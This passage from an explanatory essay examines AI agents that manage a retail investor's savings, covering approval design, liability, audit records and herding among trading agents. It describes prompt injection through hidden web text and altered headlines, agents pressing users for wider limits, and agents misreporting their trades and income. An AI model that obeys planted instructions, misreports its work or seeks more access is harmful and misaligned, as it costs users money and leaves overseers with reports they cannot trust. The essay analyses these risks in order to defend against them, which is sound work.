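| Money left for the car | $12,000 | None | $12,000 |

The last row may matter most to Ana. Only $6,000 of her safe money is long-term savings, so the other $12,000 would have to come from the car. The agent could tell her:

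> This would put 30% of your savings into one industry. If the stock market halved, you would lose about $25,500, compared with $12,000 now. It would also use up the $12,000 you set aside for a car. If you put in $6,000 instead, you would keep the car money.

It should then ask whether she still wants the car, whether her job or spending has changed, and whether she wants this fund in particular or just more money in stocks. The last question could lead her to take less risk. Under the assumptions behind the 31% default, the semiconductor fund would have to beat cash by about 7% a year to suit even a bold investor better than the broad fund, which is assumed to beat cash by 4%, the figure used for stocks in general. "Are you sure?" would be a worse question, because she could answer it without reading anything.

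Suppose Ana replies that she will keep her old car, that her job is secure and that she wants this fund. After 24 hours, the broker's own screen shows her the figures again and she approves. She has to transfer the car money herself, because the agent can see it but can't move it. The broker then allows one purchase above the usual limit, and the product stores a record:

| Part of the record | Entry |
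|---|---|
| Request | Ana's own words, with the time and the app she used |
| Facts | $3,000 of spending a month, $18,000 emergency fund untouched, car postponed |
| Explanation | The exact text and figures she saw |
| Permission | One purchase of the named fund, up to $18,000, with no borrowing |
| Approval | Her confirmation on the broker's screen, with the time |
| Expiry | The end of the fifth business day after approval |
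| Result | The order, its price and any difference from the permission |

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that once an agent can start payments, market participants need to know who authorised each action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent chose and whether the service arrived. This list doesn't include the facts and the explanation Ana was given, but without them nobody could later tell whether she understood what she approved.

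When the permission expires, the agent can no longer buy more of the fund, but Ana keeps what she has. The agent's trading rule also needs updating. Otherwise, at the next quarterly check, the agent would find too much in stocks and start selling the fund she had just chosen.

### Approval by habit

If the agent asked Ana to approve every $20 trade this carefully, she would soon stop reading the requests. OpenAI warns that a very narrow scope can train users to confirm everything automatically. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily under closer control.

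The largest body of evidence on how people manage such permissions comes from users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments collected from late January to late April 2026. The researchers used a language model to pick out 73,093 first-hand accounts and label what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer got it.

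People got what they wanted in most posts about the agent finishing tasks (68%) or saving them time (76%), but in only 29% of posts about the work of supervising the agent and 11% of posts about exposure to risk. Posts about risk mostly described the access people had granted rather than harm they had suffered.

Users who wrote about oversight objected to approval requests only when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they couldn't answer. One user never saw the requests because the agent ran on a machine without a screen. Another was content with a single rule that nothing went out without a human's approval. Alerts were less useful than firm limits. One user had set an alert for when messages to the model grew too long, but the agent still ran far past that threshold and added to the bill.

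Ma and colleagues recommend a spending ceiling that the agent can't exceed, a narrow default that users can widen, and approvals that remain valid within the scope the user granted. Under these rules, Ana would approve routine rebalancing once, perhaps for a year, and the agent would interrupt her only for actions outside that approval. Requests should go to her phone because she rarely opens her computer.

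The study is observational and, by its own account, doesn't show that a narrower default would have prevented an incident. The people who posted were early adopters, one person may have written many of the posts, and few were managing life savings. Some also became less cautious, including a user who was trying to get the agent a phone number and a debit card. A narrow default gives Ana a safer start, but it can't stop her from widening it carelessly.

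### Consent that is too vague, or comes from somebody else

Ana might reply to the agent's explanation with "fine, do what you think is best". She hasn't said whether her consent covers $6,000, $18,000 or every future purchase, so the agent should propose a specific fund, amount and expiry, and wait for her to approve them. If she says "be more aggressive", the agent can offer the next portfolio on its menu, but it shouldn't infer that she wants to borrow or to concentrate on a single industry.

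Apparent consent can also come from a stranger. An article about chip makers might contain hidden text telling AI agents to move half of their users' savings into a particular token. Under the Model Spec, text from web pages and other tools has no authority unless the user or developer delegates some to it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article that ends with a line asking the assistant to search her email for social security numbers and forward them. The assistant should point out the line and ask whether she meant it.

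A model may fail to notice planted text, or may obey it. Having Ana approve on a separate screen helps, because text on a web page can't trigger the approval. But the planted text could still influence which fund the agent proposes and how the agent describes it, and she might approve in good faith. The screen should therefore take the fund's name, fees and risk from the broker's records, and a payee's name from the bank, rather than from the agent's summary. It should also show when a request began with something the agent read.

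### An agent that argues for more freedom

An agent sometimes has a good reason to ask for wider limits. If a $1,000 order limit forces it to split a sensible rebalancing trade into six orders, Ana might well want to raise the limit. The Model Spec lets the model ask for a broader scope if that would substantially improve the result. It also prohibits the model from pursuing money, data or access as goals in themselves, or trying to sell the user more of the developer's services.

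The agent controls most of what Ana hears. It could ask for permission on a day when her portfolio has risen, mention only the trades she missed, or keep asking until she gives in. It could do this without a hidden motive, because a model that has learned to complete tasks may treat a limit as an obstacle. Ana may also judge the agent's argument poorly, just as people in the laboratory study preferred an extroverted adviser whose advice was worse.

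The product can reduce this pressure by separating the request from the approval. The agent would send its reason to ordinary code, which would show Ana a standard form with the current limit, the proposed limit and the largest loss under each. If she refuses, the agent should not repeat the request for, say, three months unless her circumstances change. A reviewer should also check how often the agent asks and how often users agree. If nearly everyone agrees within a few seconds, the form probably isn't working.

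### Panic, warnings and delays

People also change their minds in a hurry, and a standard warning is unlikely to slow them down. In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha showed people advertisements for a fund with high past returns. The usual US disclaimer, that past performance doesn't guarantee future results, made no detectable difference to how people responded. A stronger warning that high returns generally don't last made them more cautious. This is a good reason for Ana's agent to tell her about $25,500 and a car rather than that "investments can go down as well as up".

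The evidence on delays is thinner. In *Waiting to Choose* (2022), Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova found that people who had to wait between learning about a choice and making it were more willing to hold out for a larger, later reward. That study tested patience, and its result may not carry over to investment risk. Since October 2023, Britain has required firms to make new customers wait 24 hours before their first crypto purchase, but the effect of the wait is hard to separate from that of the warnings and tests that came with it. Still, a day's delay costs very little on average for a long-term holding, so it doesn't take strong evidence to justify one.

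The wait has to come before the purchase, because if Ana could cancel afterwards at the original price, she could cancel only when the price had fallen and keep any gains. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from many financial contracts that they sign at a distance, but excludes products whose price moves with the market.

Panic selling is a harder case because it reduces risk, and changes that reduce risk normally need no waiting period. Daniel Elkind, Andrew Lo and colleagues studied more than 650,000 US brokerage accounts in *When Do Investors Freak Out?* (2022). About 31% of the investors who suddenly sold most of their shares did not return to the stock market during the years the data covered, so many stayed out long after the fall that prompted them to sell.

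If the market falls by 30% and Ana tells her agent to sell everything, the agent should remind her that she has $18,000 for emergencies and doesn't expect to need the money in stocks for decades. It can offer to sell half now and ask again in a week. If she repeats the instruction, it should sell, because she may have just lost her job or discovered that she can't bear losses she once thought she could, and the agent can't be sure that prices won't fall further. It should still agree a date with her to reconsider the decision.

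### How much to protect Ana from her own choice

Ana could open her broker's app and buy the semiconductor fund in a minute, without being asked about her car. If the agent makes the process too slow, she may do that and lose the one check that covers all her savings together, which is a reason to keep the process short. But an agent also removes much of the effort that used to give people time to reconsider.

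The user's capacity for loss is the best basis for deciding whether the agent should depart from the default. If she understands her request and could absorb the loss, the agent should carry it out, even if it calculates that a broad fund would probably serve her better. If the request would put her emergency fund or borrowed money at risk, the agent should decline and explain why, though she can still do it herself.

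The broker may disagree with Ana about what she can delegate. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a user can have an agent operate her account. They define a delegation right as the user's revocable power to let software act within her existing permissions without taking over her identity. In their economic model, letting a platform block any agent discourages users and developers from investing in useful ones, but giving users complete control leads developers to spend too little on preventing harm to other people.

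Their compromise protects agents that meet a checkable standard, including explicit authorisation, an audit record and a way for the user to revoke access. A platform could refuse an agent that failed the standard, but couldn't refuse one just because it was software. Zhang and Xu describe their simulations as illustrative, so the simulations don't show how large the benefit would be. The principle would still help Ana, because her broker could reject an agent that keeps no record of her approvals but couldn't force her to use the broker's own agent.

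### Who bears the loss

Suppose the semiconductor fund falls by 40% in the year after Ana buys it, reducing her $18,000 to $10,800. If buying it was her idea, the explanation was accurate, and the agent bought exactly what she approved, she is responsible for the $7,200 loss.

The answer could change if the fund wasn't Ana's idea. A regulated robo-adviser that recommended it would still owe her suitable advice, and her approval wouldn't make an unsuitable recommendation suitable. Her consent also means little if the agent gave her false information, for example by describing the fund as diversified when it isn't. If she connected the agent herself, though, it is unsettled whether any company owes her suitable advice.

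Now suppose that Ana approved $18,000 and the agent bought $25,000. The fall costs her $10,000, of which $7,200 comes from the amount she approved and $2,800 from the rest. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act treats a human agent's violation similarly. Under the Mississippi Secretary of State's published version, an agent who violates the Act must restore the property to the value it would have had without the violation. On that basis, Ana could claim the $2,800, plus any interest the unapproved $7,000 would have earned in her savings account.

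The Act gives her less protection against the bank or broker. A business that accepts a notarised power of attorney in good faith can usually rely on it even if the agent is exceeding their authority, provided the business doesn't know that. The official comment explains that this places the risk of an invalid document on the person who granted the power, because businesses would otherwise be reluctant to accept one. That person can then sue the human agent. If courts protected brokers in the same way when software exceeds its authority, Ana would need a claim against the developer to have any chance of compensation.

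Payments have their own rules, which vary widely by country. US law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers from her bank account. This limit generally doesn't apply if she gave the person who made the transfers access to the account and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting transfers from that person. It is unclear how this exception applies to software, but a bank could argue that Ana gave her agent access. In Britain, banks must reimburse up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. Neither rule covers an investment that simply loses value.

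A signed mandate would help establish what happened. AP2 lists the user, the developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who might be accountable for a wrong transaction, and its mandates and receipts can show what each of them agreed to. The protocol leaves others to decide who pays. This evidence can also count against Ana, since a clear record of her approval makes it harder to argue that the agent acted without it.

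Insurance could cover some of the remaining gap. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that users currently bear most of the risk that an agent carries out a task badly. It proposes a standard under which a third party holds the agent's fee until someone has checked the work. If the agent needs control of the user's money first, as it does for trading, an underwriter would charge a premium and promise to compensate the user for specified failures. The agent's provider might also have to put up collateral.

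If one order in 1,000 went wrong and cost $2,800 on average, the underwriter would need to charge $2.80 an order just to cover its expected payouts. That might be affordable for an agent that trades a few times a year. But the underwriter would need a precise definition of failure, and "the agent misunderstood me" is hard to prove if Ana's only instruction was to look after her savings. The record of her request, the explanation and her approval would make such a policy easier to write. Hua and colleagues tested their proposal only in simulation and left the pricing to the underwriter.

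## Checking results and the effects of many agents acting alike

Good records help settle disputes after a loss, but the firm that runs Ana's agent also needs to know whether the default is working before anyone complains. Suppose 10,000 customers each have $10,000 in Ana's original default, which is half balanced fund and half short-term government debt, with a volatility of about 5%.

### What to measure

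| Measure | Target | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Within a tenth of the target portfolio's volatility over the same days | Accounts that swing more than the portfolio they are meant to hold |
| Cost | Under $20 a year on $10,000, counting fund fees, spreads and any tax that trading brings forward | A rise in the number of trades per user |
| Breaches of limits | No completed order outside a limit | Any completed breach, or a rise in rejected orders |
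| Users who ever change the default | None | Most changes go the same way, or follow a request from the agent |
| Losses in a falling market | Close to the dollar figure the agent gave each user | Larger losses, or many users selling near the low |

The thresholds are judgements, but a firm can check most of these measures within a year. With n daily returns, the typical error in an estimate of volatility is about 1/√(2n) of the true figure. A year has about 250 trading days, so the error is about 4.5%, and a portfolio with a true volatility of 5% will usually have a measured volatility between 4.6% and 5.4%. Crashes make the estimate less precise. The comparison has to cover the same days because a high-risk account can look safe in a calm year.

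Breaches are also quick to assess. If n orders go through without a breach, the breach rate is probably below 3/n. So if 10,000 agents place four orders each in a year and no order breaks a limit, the rate is probably below about one in 13,000. This assumes that breaches are independent, but one software error could cause thousands in a morning. The firm should count rejected orders too, since they show how often the model submits orders it shouldn't.

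The share of users who change the default is harder to interpret. Many pension savers keep a default they wouldn't have chosen, so if only 5% of users change theirs, the rest may be content or may never have looked. The direction of the changes is more useful. If four in five of the users who change the default ask for less risk, it is probably too risky for many of the others.

Average losses can hide the worst cases. In the leveraged fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, liquidations were 3.2% of closed positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. The firm should report losses for the worst-hit tenth of users as well as the average. It should also measure each user's actual losses, including those from selling at a low price. If the balanced fund falls by a fifth and the government debt holds its value, each user should be down about $1,000, and the firm needs to find out why anyone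 is down $2,500.

### Why a good return proves little

None of these measures shows whether an agent can beat the market. Suppose an agent that picks shares beats an index fund by 6 percentage points in its first year, and its developer proposes giving it more freedom. The agent's tracking error is the standard deviation of the yearly gap between its return and the fund's. If the tracking error is 10%, an agent with no skill would do at least this well in about 27% of years.

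Over T years, the typical error in the average gap is the tracking error divided by √T. Dividing the average gap by that error gives a t-statistic, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they treat an edge as real. Setting the t-statistic to 2 and solving for T gives:

years needed = (2 × tracking error / edge)²

| True edge a year | 2% tracking error | 5% tracking error | 10% tracking error |
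|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 years | 100 years | 400 years |
| 2 points | 4 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| 4 points | 1 year | about 6 years | 25 years |

The short times in the first column have little practical use, because an agent with a 2% tracking error holds nearly the same shares as the index and has little scope to earn a large edge. The formula also understates the time needed. After 25 years, an agent with a true edge of 2 points and a tracking error of 5% has only an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. For an 80% chance, it needs about 50 years, by which time its developer will have replaced the model dozens of times.

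Measuring returns daily instead of yearly makes an estimate of volatility more precise, but the precision of an estimated average return depends on how many years the data cover, not on how often returns are measured.

Pooling results from thousands of users helps less than expected, because their agents trade in the same market on the same days. When Barton and colleagues treated positions opened on the same day as independent, their margins of error were about 2.5 times too narrow. Luck with timing also produced larger differences than many of those they wanted to measure. In one comparison, the same set-up lost $88 on one schedule and made $21 on another offset by 15 minutes. Groups of agents with identical prompt templates ended about $3,500 apart.

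### What a firm can judge sooner

Observers can identify an agent's habits from its choices much sooner than they can judge its skill from its profits. Barton and colleagues could measure within a day which trades their agents favoured, but they needed weeks to measure results, even in a fleet that typically held positions for about two hours.

The firm can also check whether the agent did what it said. The test in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, is whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from records alone. The survey ranks evidence as an auditor would, with records from a broker or exchange first and the agent's own explanation last.

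In an invented example from the survey, an agent reads a headline that has been altered to say analysts upgraded the chip maker Nvidia. The agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, then buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. By its own account it holds 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. A reviewer who read only the agent's explanation would not notice that the headline was false or that 200 shares were missing.

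Ren and colleagues list five things the reviewer needs: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human approval. The studies they classified recorded at most three of these. The record of Ana's semiconductor purchase included her request and approval, but it should also have included the model version and what the agent had read.

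Agents have misreported their own trading. One agent in Barton and colleagues' leveraged fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Other agents reported income from funding payments on a simulated platform that paid none. Barton and colleagues no longer accept an agent's own profit figures as evidence.

Running the model again on the same inputs is an unreliable way to check its decisions. According to Ren and colleagues, frontier models in one study repeated their decisions only 50% to 96% of the time. Ana's default is easier to audit because its trading rule is fixed. If the broker's records show that her stock share was 24% at the quarterly check, ordinary code can calculate what the agent should have bought and compare that with the order it placed.

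After a year of clean records, the firm could reasonably let an agent make routine rebalancing trades without approval, or raise its order limit. The same records wouldn't justify letting it pick shares, because that takes a different ability from following rules. They also give little evidence of how the agent would act under pressure, so the firm should run it through a simulated crash before loosening its controls.

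### When one fleet bought the same token

Each account could pass every check described so far while the accounts together cause a problem. In Barton and colleagues' memecoin fleet, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token, FEET, within one hour on 1 March 2026. At the peak, they placed 441 buy orders in a minute. Of the 908 agents that bought on the token's launch day, 82 still held it when the researchers checked, and 89% of those were losing money.

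The fleet's portfolios also grew more alike. On a scale from 0 (no tokens in common) to 1 (the same tokens), the average overlap between pairs of agents rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the 21-day run. The researchers also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. The fleet made about 100 transactions every ten minutes, so many of the cascades may have been coincidences, but the rush into FEET is much harder to explain that way.

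All these agents ran on one model and had only 12 tokens to choose from, so agents in a fleet with more models and tokens might behave less alike. But the software around a model can also make agents act alike. In the leveraged fleet, agents saw a list of nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. They chose from this list 46.5% of the time, compared with the 8.9% expected from random picks. The third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, attracted about 1.75 times as many purchases as the fourth, which was not. A designer who shows thousands of agents the same "top movers" therefore influences what they buy.

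### Experiments on herding

Economists usually reserve "herding" for investors who ignore their own information and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a study for the US Federal Reserve, tests for this by repeating an experiment first run on 32 finance professionals. Each trader gets a private but imperfect clue about an asset's value and can see how earlier traders acted.

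Four language models followed their own private clue 61–97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their clue because of others' trades in 0–9% of decisions, and the professionals did so in about 20%. The models sometimes relied too heavily on their own clue, since others' trades can contain useful information. When the researchers explained how to maximise profit, the models copied others more often when this was profitable, though they still tended to favour their own clue.

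However, agents can act alike without copying anyone if they share a weakness. Hansen and Lee used coloured labels as clues, and the models made very few sensible choices when red meant that the asset was probably valuable and green meant that it probably wasn't. A thousand agents could all make that mistake without seeing one another's trades.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of similarity in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its value. The rest was correlated between models, and more strongly for more capable ones. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies.

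As with shares in a portfolio, adding agents averages out the errors specific to each one but not the errors they have in common. In the researchers' data, a single model's errors had a variance of 0.021, and even an unlimited number of agents would reduce that only to 0.010, about half. The link with capability is less certain, because it is based on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more language models they put in place of traders who bought and sold at random, the closer the price stayed to the true value. But when every agent received commentary that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors in a market of only language models were five to seven times as large as those in a market of only random traders. The commentary also told the agents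 to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they obey planted instructions. Such instructions are still a realistic danger for agents that read the same websites.

Other simulated markets give mixed results. Models in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) kept prices near true value in markets where people tend to create bubbles, but the models' final wealth varied less than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that it is hard to predict whether a market of language models will produce a bubble. Ren and colleagues found no study that applied standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets.

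### Rules that steady prices

A shared rule can calm markets if it has everyone trade against price moves. Target-date funds follow such a rule. NBER's *Target Date Funds and Stock Market Dynamics* explains that these funds must sell some stocks after a rise to restore their fixed mix, while many individual investors buy what has just gone up.

Parker, Schoar and Sun report in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics* that the growth of target-date funds has turned many inattentive savers into investors who sell stocks after they do well. When the stock market does well, shares that these funds hold heavily earn lower returns than they otherwise would. The researchers conclude that further growth in the funds may dampen volatility. Ana's default should have a similar effect, because her balanced fund and her agent's quarterly check both lead to buying stocks after a fall.

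The default also adds money to index funds, and economists disagree about how much these funds distort prices. An index fund buys shares without judging whether they are worth the price, so as more people use index funds, fewer investors check prices. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all information, because nobody would then earn anything by gathering it. By the same logic, passive investing can spread only so far, because anyone who did the research could profit from badly priced shares.

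Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche estimate in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (2025) that when some investors stop reacting to prices, others make up for only about two-thirds of the effect. They conclude that 20 years of growth in passive investing has made demand for individual shares about 11% less responsive to price. But Jeffrey Coles, Davidson Heath and Matthew Ringgenberg find in *On Index Investing* (2022) that although more index investing led people to gather less information about companies, it did not make prices less informative.

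For Ana's default, the effect would be tiny either way. A million users with $3,000 each in stocks would hold $3 billion. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that each dollar moved into stocks raises the market's total value by about five dollars, which is at the high end of the estimates under debate. At that rate, the $3 billion would add $15 billion, or less than 0.03%, to a US market worth more than $50 trillion.

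### What would make a shared default dangerous

One danger is that agents with identical triggers will trade at the same time. Suppose a million agents check their users' portfolios on the first trading day of each quarter. If the balanced fund has fallen by a third, each agent moves about $830 from government debt into the fund, for a total of $830 million in one day. Those purchases would support prices, but other traders could predict them, buy first and sell to the agents at a higher price. If the software gives each user a random check date, the same orders average about $13 million a day over the quarter. Wide bands also help, because most price moves then trigger no orders, and the extra drift does users very little harm.

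Triggers that sell after a fall are much worse. In October 1987, many US institutions used "portfolio insurance", which sold more stock-market futures as prices dropped. Share prices fell by more than 20% in one day, and a presidential task force blamed this selling for part of the fall. If a million agents each sold $5,000 of a fund after a 10% loss, they would sell $5 billion at once, which could push prices down far enough to set off agents with a 12% trigger. Ana's loss pause doesn't sell anything, and it depends on how much each user has paid in and when, so agents wouldn't all stop buying at the same moment.

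It is also dangerous for many agents to use the same fund or bank. If the $830 million came out of one $5 billion government debt fund, the fund would lose a sixth of its money and might have to sell assets at poor prices, at the expense of the remaining investors. The firm could cap its customers' combined share of any fund at, say, 5%, and spread the rest over several funds with similar holdings.

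Bank deposits could move even faster. If a million agents could each move an $18,000 emergency fund to whichever bank paid the highest interest rate, they could withdraw $18 billion from one bank in a day over a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Ana's agent can see her emergency fund but can't move it, which removes this risk and several others.

Experiments give little basis for predicting how agents would behave in a run. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to leave a fund early, when each departure makes staying less attractive for the others. Programs that learned by trial and error left too often, because a few bad experiences outweighed many good ones. Language models weren't put off by the occasional default, but they disagreed about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed.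 Anand and colleagues think the findings also apply to runs on banks and stablecoins. Insured cash is a safer default option for many agents to share, partly because depositors have less reason to run.

A common model error is the hardest danger to remove. Letting users choose between models from different companies helps less than it seems to, given Ross and colleagues' results. Three other measures are more promising:

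- The order check blocks trades based on headlines or forecasts, so a shared misreading of the news can't become a shared trade.
- The firm releases a new model, or a new version of the order check, to 1% of accounts and watches them for a few weeks before updating the rest.
- The software stops new orders across the firm if far more agents than usual trade the same way within an hour.

To set the last of these, the firm needs a measure of "far more than usual". The economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed one in 1992:

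herding = |share of traders who bought − usual share| − gap expected by chance

If 90 of 100 agents that trade a fund are buying and the usual share of buyers is 50%, the gap is 0.40. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04, and subtracting that gives a herding measure of 0.36. Lakonishok and colleagues found an average of only 0.027 among US pension managers. Quarterly rebalancing after a crash would also score high, so the software should exclude trades that the default requires.

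### What financial-stability bodies said in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk (Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025). The Bank of England made a similar point in a policy paper that year, but added that more personalised investment strategies could reduce herding (PYMNTS, *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*).

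AI advice that looks personal may not vary much between clients, which would weaken that argument against a shared default. When Ross and Lo made GPT-5.4 search the web before advising, the average overlap between clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap also rose for two of the other three models. A written default at least lets the firm know in advance what its customers will hold.

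In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was running simulations focused on herding in sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June, it joined the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements in *Project Logos* (2026), which places language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market. The project is still running.

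The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, made the most specific proposals in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (2026). Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The remedies under study include building public-policy goals into agents' objectives, and circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading across a market. Adrian, in a contribution to the same conference (ECB, 2026), cautioned that such tools may work less well in private or fragmented markets.

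Hall's tone had changed by November 2026. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets rely on. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them. It also warned that shared technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together.

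Most of this concerns professional trading, and agents like Ana's are still a small part of the market. If each of the 150,000 or so agentic accounts at Robinhood held $10,000, the total would be $1.5 billion. But the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record its advisers discussing whether widely used AI tools could sway customers' behaviour at scale. The minutes also record a suggestion that agents which actively drive that behaviour would need stronger controls, including a way to halt them. A halt to trading would stop Ana from selling her funds, which is another reason to keep her emergency money in the bank.
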